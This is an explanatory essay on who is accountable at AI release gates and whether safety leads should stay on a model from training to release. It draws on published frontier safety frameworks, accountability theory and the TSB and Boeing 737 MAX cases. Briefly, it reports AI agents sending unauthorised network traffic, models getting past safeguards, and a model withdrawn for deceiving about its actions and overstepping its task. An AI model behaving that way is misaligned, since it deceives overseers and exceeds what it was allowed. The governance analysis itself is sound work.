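# Accountable safety leads and staff continuity across AI release gates

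## What is a release gate, and what does it mean to be accountable at one?

A release gate is a point in an AI model's development where the company building it decides whether it may go on to the next stage, such as further training, use by the company's own staff or public release. The model goes on only if it meets conditions that the company or a regulator set beforehand. The time from the start of training to public release is the model cycle, and it contains several gates.

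Many gates come from frontier safety frameworks, the rules that companies publish for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it agrees to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the model's risks acceptable.

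"Release gate" also has a narrower sense in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), where it means a regulator's check before deployment. The wider sense is better suited to asking who is accountable for a model, because much of what determines a release happens earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

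### One model from training to release

Before a company trains a hypothetical model, Tern, it has no model to test, so it decides whether to commit the computing power based on a forecast. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes one way to make this forecast. Staff record the model's expected capabilities, planned uses and computing power, then choose and test a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other companies. Whoever decides at a later gate needs the forecast and the reasons for choosing those comparison models. Without the forecast, they could not tell whether Tern's ability in laboratory biology, for example, was far greater than expected.

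While Tern trains, staff test it at intervals and decide whether to continue, investigate further or stop. Most of these tests are automated and need few resources. Under the European Commission's code, each company chooses its own trigger points for them, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a stage of development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's policy, under which the company screens a model during pre-training (the long first phase of learning from bulk data), again when that phase ends, and again before deployment. If a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level, meaning that it could create an entirely new way to cause severe harm, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company, at least on paper, to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

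Someone who takes over after this stage needs more than a list of passed tests. The list wouldn't show whether Tern came within a point of the limit on a hacking test, or behaved oddly in a way that nobody followed up. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in May 2026 OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in internal training and evaluation runs, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They do not attribute the delay to a change of staff, but an observation that nobody has yet explained is easily left out when one person briefs another on results.

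Next the company decides whether its own staff may use Tern, perhaps as an agent that writes code and runs experiments. It bases this decision on the test results so far and the controls around the model inside the company. Outsiders see very little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts internal use with public release, where visible problems draw scrutiny and companies often respond with improvements. It adds that today's choices about internal use shape the systems that later reach the public. For instance, Tern might write part of the test suite that the company will use to evaluate it. So the person at the next gate needs to know what the model had access to and what it worked on. Companies that follow the European Commission's code describe this in their report on the model, including any part the model played in developing, overseeing or evaluating models.

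Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a later review of certain decisions at this gate. In risk reports that come out every three to six months, the company discusses how it made certain decisions between reports to use a model internally, and whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. Whoever writes such a review depends on the notes or memories of the people who made the decisions.

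The fullest assessment comes before release. Staff ask whether Tern has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protection, and whether the protection in place is good enough. At OpenAI, they record the answers in a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later.

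Some of the evidence at this point is second-hand. The European Commission's code allows a company to reuse those parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and somebody has to judge whether they are. That person needs to know both the earlier conclusion and the assumptions behind it, such as which version of Tern the testers had and which tools they gave it.

A release decision covers whether to release a model, how to release it, and under what conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the procedure for making this decision a "deployment decision protocol". The company might open Tern to users in steps, or keep it on its own servers instead of letting people download it. It bases the decision on the residual risk, which is the risk left once the safeguards are in place. Under the European Commission's code, the company records why it finds that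 risk acceptable, how it reached the decision, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a similar commitment to document the justification and the conditions under which it may fail. That list of conditions may be the most useful part of the record for a newcomer, because it shows what would have changed the last decision-maker's mind.

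After release, the company watches for incidents and can restrict Tern or withdraw it. Under the European Commission's code, the company has to revisit its report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. This could be because one of the listed conditions has come true, the model has gained new tools, people have begun to use it differently, or there has been a serious incident or near miss. A company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Whoever monitors the model has to know the assumptions behind the release decision.

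Tern can then serve as a comparison model in the forecast for its successor, so a misjudgement about Tern can carry over into the next cycle. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" for a related problem, in which a company trains or deploys a new generation before it has properly assessed the remaining uncertainties about the previous one.

### Doing, advising, approving and being accountable

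People at a gate have four roles. The engineer who runs the biology tests on Tern does the work. The panel that reads her results and recommends a stricter filter advises. The executive who accepts the recommendation and allows the release gives sign-off, which is a recorded approval by a named person or body stating that the model has met the gate's conditions. The accountable person is the one who must explain the release to the board if the filter fails six months later, and who may lose their job over the answer.

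Companies in many industries draw up a chart called a RACI matrix, whose letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends making one when a company sets its objectives for an AI system. In the chart, "responsible" means doing the work, which often causes confusion. The chart also has no column for approval. That does no harm while the person who approves is also the one accountable, but these can become different people. A deputy may sign while the executive is on leave, or the executive may sign and then resign.

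The safety lead, the person in charge of the safety work on a model, could hold any of the four jobs. At some companies the safety staff advise and the chief executive or other leaders decide, so the person with "safety" in their title may not be the one who answers for the release.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a precise definition of accountability, though it concerns the institutions of the European Union rather than AI. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them, but does not require the forum to impose any. Without the possibility of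 consequences, an official who explains a decision is only providing information.

By this standard, the person who signs Tern's release form is accountable only if somebody can call them in for questioning and consequences can follow. Publishing a long safety report is not enough, because openness alone gives no particular forum the job of questioning anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI companies. They argue that a record of who decided makes that person answerable, but that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

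The structure of Bovens's definition applies easily to AI companies, but the forums apply less well. A European official may face a parliament, an audit office and the courts, whereas a safety lead answers mainly to an employer. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Because accountability in Bovens's account concerns past conduct, people may have to explain their decisions after they have moved to another post or company.

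### A person, a committee or an office

Accountability is hard to pin down in large organisations because many people handle a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and staff turnover is part of it. New members of a committee take over its habits, add some rules of their own, and often leave before anyone can see that the rules worked badly. He describes what remains as "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He was describing public bodies, but the problem doesn't depend on their being public, and the same conditions exist in an AI company with several gates and a changing staff.

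One remedy, which Rosenbacke and colleagues want for every consequential decision about a frontier model, is to make a particular person accountable. Others must be able to question that person afterwards, and a committee, function or title is not a substitute. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not want the person to carry the blame for a failure of the whole institution, so they also want the record to show who supplied the evidence and who objected. This is closest to what Bovens calls individual accountability, under which each official answers for what he or she actually contributed, and which he considers the fairest arrangement. Its practical weakness in a company is that once the person has left, the board can no longer dismiss them, and what they knew is lost unless they wrote it down.

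A committee copes better with a departure. If one of seven members resigns, six still remember why the committee let Tern through. But it is harder to say who is accountable for the decision. Holding every member accountable for the whole result treats the member who pushed for release the same as the one who argued against it, and Bovens accepts this method only in special circumstances, such as in small bodies whose members decide as equals.

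The duty can instead belong to an office, which continues when its holder leaves. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to maintain the position of the officer who carries out its policy, whoever holds it. Somebody then always has the duty, but a new holder becomes accountable for Tern without having seen any of its earlier gates. Bovens notes that accountability by rank can strike people as unjust, because it follows formal position and not what each official did. That objection clearly applies when a successor has to explain a predecessor's decision.

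A company can combine these forms by creating an office, publishing the name of its current holder and having a committee advise that person. The company then always has a named accountable person, but three different people may hold the office during one model cycle.

### Whether one person should answer, and whether that person should stay

Whether a single person should be accountable at a gate is a separate question from whether the same person should be accountable at the next one. Continuity here means that the same person holds the same responsibility for a model from one gate to the next.

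A company can have accountability without staff continuity, and the reverse. Tern's maker could name one accountable person for training, another for internal use and a third for release, which would make accountability clear but provide no continuity. Or it could leave every decision to a committee whose members never change, with no particular person to question. Rosenbacke and colleagues address accountability in their proposal but hardly address continuity. They insist that a company must not replace the named person in order to erase the trail, but they would accept a different name on each decision if the trail survived.

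The case for naming an accountable person does not by itself justify keeping the same person in the post. Naming someone solves the problem if nobody could say who approved Tern, but not if the person who approved it had never heard about the odd behaviour during training. In the second case, keeping the same person might have helped, but so might a better handover, which is the transfer of responsibility, knowledge and open concerns from one post-holder to the next.

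The safety lead may leave between two of Tern's gates, for example after approving internal use but before the tests for release. The new lead then has to rely on someone else's assessments of a model still in development. The lead may also leave between models, after Tern is released but before training starts on the next one. Even then, the new lead inherits old judgements along with Tern, which still needs monitoring. OpenAI expects that many safeguards will serve for more than one deployment, and that most deployments may need few new ones.

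A reorganisation can also break continuity even if nobody leaves. Suppose the company moves the checks on internal use from Tern's safety lead to the product division. The lead keeps the same title and staff, but someone else now decides at one of the gates, and there may be no handover meeting because nobody has left. Continuity is not broken when a lead gets a new title but keeps the same duty for the same model. A count of resignations and appointments would therefore miss the reorganisation and wrongly include the change of title.

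## Why might it matter that the same person stays?

Keeping one safety lead on a model from training to release might help in four ways. A lead who expects to answer for the result may take more care over it (foresight). The lead also remembers things nobody wrote down (unwritten knowledge). If the model causes harm, investigators can more easily work out who was responsible (attribution). And a lead who knows the model well may be better placed to block its release (standing to refuse). Each benefit depends on a condition that a long stay in the post does not guarantee.

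### Foresight

Suppose that shortly before Tern's release its safety lead begins to doubt one of the safeguards. Delaying the release would certainly cost the lead something, such as a bonus or the goodwill of the chief executive. Call this cost D. If the release goes ahead, there is a probability p that harm follows, which would cost the lead C in lost pay and reputation. But the lead pays C only if somebody still holds them responsible when the harm comes to light, which has probability s. A lead who weighed only these personal costs would delay when

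s × p × C > D

In a made-up example, p is 5%, C is 100 and D is 3. Going ahead then has an expected cost of 5 × s, so the lead delays only if s is above 0.6. If s is 0.3, the expected cost is 1.5 and the release goes ahead. That lead would delay only if the probability of harm were above 10%, whereas a lead who was certain to answer for the outcome would delay at anything above 3%.

A company can raise s, the probability that the lead is held responsible when harm appears, by keeping the lead in the post until any harm would have appeared, or by making sure they can still be held responsible after they leave. Let q be the probability that the lead is still in the post when harm appears, and f the probability that someone holds them responsible if they have left. If a lead still in the post is always held responsible, then s = q + (1 − q) × f.

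| Arrangement | q | f | s | Expected cost of release | Lead's choice (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead will probably leave, and responsibility ends on leaving | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Release |
| Lead will probably stay | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | Delay |
| Lead will probably leave, but responsibility may follow | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | Delay |

The last two arrangements give the lead the same incentive. The need for the lead to think ahead is therefore a reason to keep them responsible over time, and keeping them in the post is only one way to do that.

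In British banking, people can be held responsible for their work in a role after they leave it. In April 2018 the retail bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which disrupted online, telephone and branch banking. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, gave up his regulated role in August 2019. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank's supervisor, fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to check that the company building the platform was ready (*Final Notice*, 2023). An AI company could copy part of this by holding back some of a lead's pay for several years, but it couldn't give itself a regulator with the power to fine former staff.

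The TSB case is also a reason not to expect too much from a high s. Abarca had worked under these rules for two years before the failure and had been instrumental in postponing the move once. Even so, the regulator judged that he relied too heavily on the builder's assurances.

The calculation leaves out conscience. A lead who would be horrified to have caused harm has a reason to delay even if nobody could trace the decision to them. The calculation also treats D as fixed, but staying might well increase it, because someone who expects to work with the same executives for years may lose more by crossing them. If D rose from 3 to 5, even a lead who was certain to answer for the outcome would have no personal incentive to delay. Most importantly, p is the lead's own estimate. If nobody has told the lead about a fault, they will put p close to zero, and then it hardly matters how long they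 expect to be accountable.

### Unwritten knowledge

Some of what a lead learns about Tern is never written down. Records tend to include conclusions but leave out people's doubts about them. The lead may know that the biology team had to repeat a test after its tools crashed, or that the engineer who reported a pass had misgivings about it.

At TSB, for example, the builder wrote to the bank that it was confident, but some tests were unfinished and several of its suppliers had attached caveats to their assurances. In his statement to colleagues, Abarca reduced this to one paragraph saying that the builder was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that it was missing from the board's papers too. A successor who inherited only that paragraph would have seen an approval with no mention of the unfinished tests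 or the caveats.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that people who oversee an organisation need to know its patterns and tendencies, including those that have not yet caused trouble. He thinks this knowledge comes largely from experience inside the organisation, and often from colleagues who have become friends. For an AI company, that might mean knowing which evaluation team gives up early when a model seems unable to do a task.

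A lead's knowledge is a reason to keep the same person only if it includes the facts relevant at the gate and those facts are still true. Impressions of Tern from early training could mislead if later training changed its behaviour. The knowledge must also be hard to pass on, or a good handover would do just as well. How much an organisation loses when the person in charge changes is an empirical question.

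### Attribution

Bovens's "problem of many hands" comes from Thompson (1980), who asked which public officials are morally responsible for a decision they share. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists the same problem among the barriers to accountability for AI.

Thompson rejects two common solutions: blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He prefers to ask whether each individual's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

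People in organisations can answer both questions with an excuse. A safety lead might say, "If I hadn't approved Tern, someone else would have." Thompson replies that every possible replacement could use the same excuse, so nobody would be responsible. A lead might also say they did not know about the fault. Thompson accepts this only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake, but should know when mistakes of that kind are likely, for instance because staff have strong incentives to finish quickly.

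Staff changes make it more believable when someone claims not to have known about a problem. Thompson observes that the people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. Turnover can cause the same separation. Tern's first lead saw the odd behaviour during training but left before the release decision, and the second lead made that decision without having heard of it. Both have a reasonable excuse, but a single lead who stayed throughout would have had both the knowledge and the power, and so neither excuse.

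This only works if the company records who decided what. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends a matrix much like a RACI chart, covering tasks from model design to incident response. To show who owned validation when Tern finished training, the matrix would need dates and the names of past owners. A company that kept this record carefully would get much of the benefit of attribution even if its leads changed often.

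Attributing responsibility to individuals has limits because, as Thompson accepts, the harm from a disaster is often greater than all their faults combined. He therefore suggests naming people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and correct its weaknesses. They can then answer for that duty even if many others contributed to the disaster.

### Standing to refuse

A lead who has followed Tern since training can argue against its release from direct experience, and colleagues can't easily claim that the lead doesn't understand the model. Someone who took over last month may defer to colleagues who have been there longer. This difference is plausible, but it matters only if the lead's refusal has some effect. If the safety lead only advises, experience makes their advice more persuasive but doesn't let them stop the release.

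Evidence from product development outside AI suggests that well-run companies keep managers in place and also give them power. For *Best Practices* (2005), auditors from the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, visited leading commercial firms and compared them with the Department of Defense. Every firm required programme managers to stay until the programme ended, as a primary way of making them accountable. The managers could also redirect money, change team members and decide whether a programme was ready to move forward. Defense Department managers could not veto new requirements or control their funding or staff.

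The auditors chose firms that were already successful, and those firms shared many good habits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tenure. The managers were also responsible for cost and schedule, whereas an AI safety lead may have to oppose the people who are. The firms also gave control to the managers they asked to stay, and that practice does seem to carry over.

In the earlier calculation, protecting a lead who refuses lowers D. If the chief executive can dismiss a lead for blocking Tern, D might be 10. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss from going ahead is at most 5, so the lead would approve the release however long they expected to be accountable for it.

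### Scapegoats, limited understanding and dependence

A serious objection is that a company can name a safety lead as the accountable person but leave the power to decide with others, so it has someone to blame but nobody is safer. A long stay makes this worse, because the lead can be blamed for every gate. Thompson gives the example of the director that a commission proposed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, who would be personally responsible for coordinating the American intelligence agencies. The director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

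The usual reply is that authority should match accountability. The two matched at the firms in the GAO study, which seldom needed to punish or remove a manager. The penalties at TSB suggest a further protection. The regulator fined the bank £18.9 million and fined Abarca separately for his own part, so his penalty did not replace the bank's. But this reply holds only if the company gives the accountable person the power to stop a release. Otherwise the objection is correct, and the executive who makes the decision should be the accountable person.

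Another objection is that nobody can understand a whole frontier model. Tern's lead can't personally check the biology tests, the server security and the training data, and another year in the job won't change that. Defenders of individual accountability can answer that the lead needs only to take reasonable steps, which is a lower standard than knowing everything. Abarca was criticized for passing on other people's assurances without finding out whether anyone had examined them critically. He did not need to be able to test the platform himself. Still, a lead who receives hundreds of assurances has to choose which to question, and the right choice is much easier to see after a failure.

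Depending on one person is also a risk. The longer Tern's lead stays, the more unwritten knowledge they hold, and the more the company loses if they fall ill or join a competitor. Better notes or a deputy who attends the same gates would reduce this risk, but either would also weaken the case for keeping the lead. Thompson warns that the friendships that keep an overseer well informed can also make them less independent. A lead who has been there from the start is also judging their own earlier decisions.

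### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful test of the argument because its chief project engineer stayed. Michael Teal held the post from August 2011 to March 2017, the month the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane as safe to fly. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that flight-control software called MCAS had contributed to both crashes.

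MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. If the sensor was wrong, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. On the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two, or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety case assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is harsh, but on these points it relies on Teal's own answers. He told them he first learned of the simulator result while preparing for his interview in 2020.

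Other people at Boeing had this information throughout. An engineer described the simulator result in an email in November 2012, and it appeared in four internal documents while Teal was in the post. In December 2015 another engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. About three months later, Teal and the programme's general manager approved a redesign that let the software act at lower speeds. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against him, and the engineer who had asked about the sensor raised concerns again. Participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was needed to deal with a faulty sensor.

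So continuity did produce some of the expected benefit, but lower in the organisation. The engineer who had worried about the sensor was still there six months later and recognised a related problem, but lacked the authority to force a change. Teal could have forced one, because the plane's configuration needed his approval, but nobody had given him a reason to.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Interview of Michael T. Teal* (2020), about 1,500 Boeing engineers worked on the plane, but they reported to the heads of their specialisms rather than directly to Teal. Those heads reviewed proposals and brought them to him with a recommendation. Teal said that he lacked expertise in some areas, relied on these specialists and typically approved what they recommended. More years in the post would not obviously have changed this, because concerns the specialists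 had dismissed were unlikely to reach him.

Foresight would have made little difference either, even with a higher s, because Teal believed that the plane was safe and so his estimate of p in the earlier calculation was very low. His other incentives favoured speed. After the first flight in January 2016 he received a bonus in Boeing shares, partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule. He left the post 19 months before the first crash. An AI safety lead who promised to stay only until release would likewise be gone before many of the possible harms appeared.

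Attribution worked better. Investigators knew whom to question because one person, Teal, had held the post and given the approval. He told them clearly that he had not known, and he argued that the plane was safe because Boeing had followed its process. By Thompson's test, his ignorance excuses him only if it was not negligent. The House committee did not put the question in those terms, but a Boeing engineer had asked about the sensor before Teal authorised the redesign.

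A safety lead at an AI company could easily end up in Teal's position, approving Tern on the basis of summaries from specialist teams. A worrying test result has to reach the lead even when the team that found it considers it harmless. The comparison is weaker after approval, because investigators could trace the crashes to a sensor and a particular piece of software, while harm from an AI model may be much harder to trace to one release decision. Teal was also responsible for engineering an entire aircraft. A safety lead has a narrower job, and so less excuse for not asking how a critical safeguard could fail.

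## Whom do company rules and AI laws hold responsible today?

AI companies' published rules mostly assign release decisions to a post, a committee or an unnamed group of leaders. Of the five American developers' frameworks compared below, only Anthropic's gives a safety officer a share of the final release decision. None of the five requires a safety lead to stay for a minimum period or sets out a handover process. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States put duties on the company, while China also requires companies to identify a responsible person.

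### Who makes the decision

If Tern's maker followed the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own experts would assess Tern's risks and draft a risk report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, would look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism would then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two would decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead.

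Tern might be released to the public between two of these periodic reports. The officer would still sign off at the time, because the role includes approving relevant decisions about individual models. But if the officer then left, a successor would approve the next report, including its account of a release that the previous officer had allowed.

The policy has no rule for when the chief executive and the officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the officer a veto. If the chief executive's view prevailed in practice, the officer would only be advising. The policy also has no special protection against dismissal for an officer who refuses, so the chief executive largely controls D, the personal loss from delaying a release in the earlier calculation.

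The officer also proposes changes to the policy, settles how to interpret it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken its own rules. This gives the board an obvious person to question, but the same person could interpret a rule leniently, approve Tern under that interpretation and then receive the complaint about it. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting staff report instead to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and by requiring that complaints about the officer reach a member of the board.

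At OpenAI, the safety specialists have less formal power over a release. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results, judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and they can decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". The group does make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, which could determine whether Tern gets a full review.

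So the chief executive is accountable for an OpenAI release, unless there is a designee. The framework does not require the company to publish a designee's name or to keep the same designee at successive gates. One executive could accept the risks of using Tern internally and another the risks of releasing it.

The person who explains a decision in public may also differ from the person with the power to make it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its task without asking. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes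 release decisions, so a board that wanted to know why the company had released a model would have to question that person.

Google is less clear about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds can go to outside users only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the same check applies to high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems. The framework does not identify the governance function. In its one-paragraph section on governance, Google states that it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels and procedures for escalating concerns.

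A member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, criticised this paragraph in the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The post welcomes other parts of the update, including earlier tracking of risks and stronger security, but points out that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. A new safety lead would need these details in the first week, and an outsider would need them to work out whom to question after a failure.

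Google has published some of the missing information elsewhere. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a separate council of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes another internal group, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King, that evaluates research, projects and collaborations. But the safety framework does not connect Ibrahim, King or the Launch Review forum to the decision that Tern's remaining risk is acceptable.

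Meta's approach is similarly collective. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which preceded its current rules, divided the process into three stages: planning, evaluation and mitigation, and decision. A central review process was meant to keep "senior decision-makers" involved from development to release. This could provide some continuity, since the same leaders might see Tern several times. But the framework did not require any of them to follow a model through repeated reviews, or make any one of them accountable.

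xAI has used a different approach, at least on paper. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company wrote that it intended to appoint "risk owners", with one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Someone who owns the risk of cyberattacks can follow it from one model to the next, so this arrangement might preserve expertise better than appointing a new lead for each model. Its weakness is that nobody necessarily owns Tern as a whole. Each of the three could find their own risk tolerable while the combined risk was too high.

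### Who can overrule it, and who finds out

Inside these companies, the forum most likely to question a decision-maker is the board.

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, normally receive the risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. They also receive the internal criticism, which is useful because a board that saw only the final report might never learn that an expert had objected. The TSB board did not get this kind of information about the caveats from the bank's suppliers.

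The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Tern adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. This exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will often find the argument attractive, and the people who run the company are badly placed to judge it impartially.

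According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April 2026, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic has also committed to showing the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. If the officer left, many people would still know what the report contained, though perhaps not why the officer found it convincing.

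OpenAI's board has a more explicit power to intervene. It can reverse a decision or require a different course of action, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", but it does not require the leaders to send it each decision and any objections, so the board may not learn of a decision it has the power to reverse. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

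The table compares the published frameworks. "Not stated" means only that the framework does not contain the answer, and the company may well have an internal rule.

| Company and framework | Evidence and advice | Final decision | Power to overrule | Who else learns of it | Names a person? | Sets a term? | Mentions handover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts draft; colleagues criticise | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central | Board, trust and at least 200 staff | No, only posts | No | No |
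| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff report; Safety Advisory Group recommends | Chief executive or designee | Board may reverse | Board committee; staff on request | No, only posts | One year for the advisory group; none for the decision-maker | No, though leaders may reappoint members to keep their knowledge |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed | "Appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Government, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk | No | No | No |
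| Meta, version 1.1 | Teams evaluate and mitigate | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Planned owner for each main risk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No | No | No |

None of these frameworks meets Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard of naming a particular person for each consequential decision. Anthropic and OpenAI come closest, because anyone who knows who held the post on a given date can tell who was accountable. That takes some care if the post changed hands during Tern's model cycle.

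The rules can also change during a model cycle. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and five of them took effect between February and July 2026. A new officer checking whether Tern properly passed an earlier gate needs the version that applied at the time, or they could mistake a change in the rules for a predecessor's lapse.

### Approval while a model is still training

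Most of these rules concentrate on deployment. OpenAI has recently proposed stricter control over training, after several incidents in which its models got past safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in August 2026 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI still used the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, to classify Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability.

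Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

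According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers would review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the training run. The head of safety would therefore have a veto over training, while the Preparedness Framework gives no safety specialist a veto over release. OpenAI had begun applying the guidelines and expected to keep adjusting them.

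Several vetoes protect better than one only if the people who hold them examine the problem separately. Suppose each of three managers has a 30% chance of missing a fault in Tern's safety case. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If all three rely on the same two-page summary and that summary omits the fault, the chance is close to 100%. Boeing's chief project engineer had this problem with the 737 MAX.

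Vetoes can also blur accountability, because each manager may assume that another has checked the difficult part. OpenAI's guidelines address this by holding the senior research managers in charge of the run responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident. The company would consider both in their performance reviews. Making these managers accountable gives them a reason to look for problems early, even though they want the run to succeed, and the head of safety can still stop them.

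However, a performance review has little effect on someone who has left. In the earlier calculation, it raises the cost C for a manager who is still at the company when the harm appears, but it does not change f, the chance that anyone holds a former manager responsible. If a fault in training is discovered only after Tern's release, the manager who ran the training may already work for a competitor.

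Under another of the guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. This would work regardless of who is the safety lead, and it would protect against a gap between two leads, when alerts might still go to the person who has left. But the guideline requires only that somebody acknowledge the alert, which a newcomer could do without understanding it.

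Mowshowitz approves of the vetoes but suggests also giving them to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse is not limited to one level of management. Technical staff may know about a fault that a summary leaves out. They also provide some continuity, since an engineer may stay with Tern while the managers above change.

By November, OpenAI was describing a broader system of gates. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when staff know least about how the model behaves, they rely more on monitoring it and isolating it from the internet. The person approving internal use therefore needs to know which of these protections they are about to remove and what those protections caught.

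OpenAI is vaguer about who conducts these reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. That leaves open whether the group sees every move, and it doesn't make one person answer for all three. OpenAI could assign that responsibility to one person when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework.

The posts that the rules mention may be unstable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with AI laws, lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

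### How the frameworks compare with ordinary risk management

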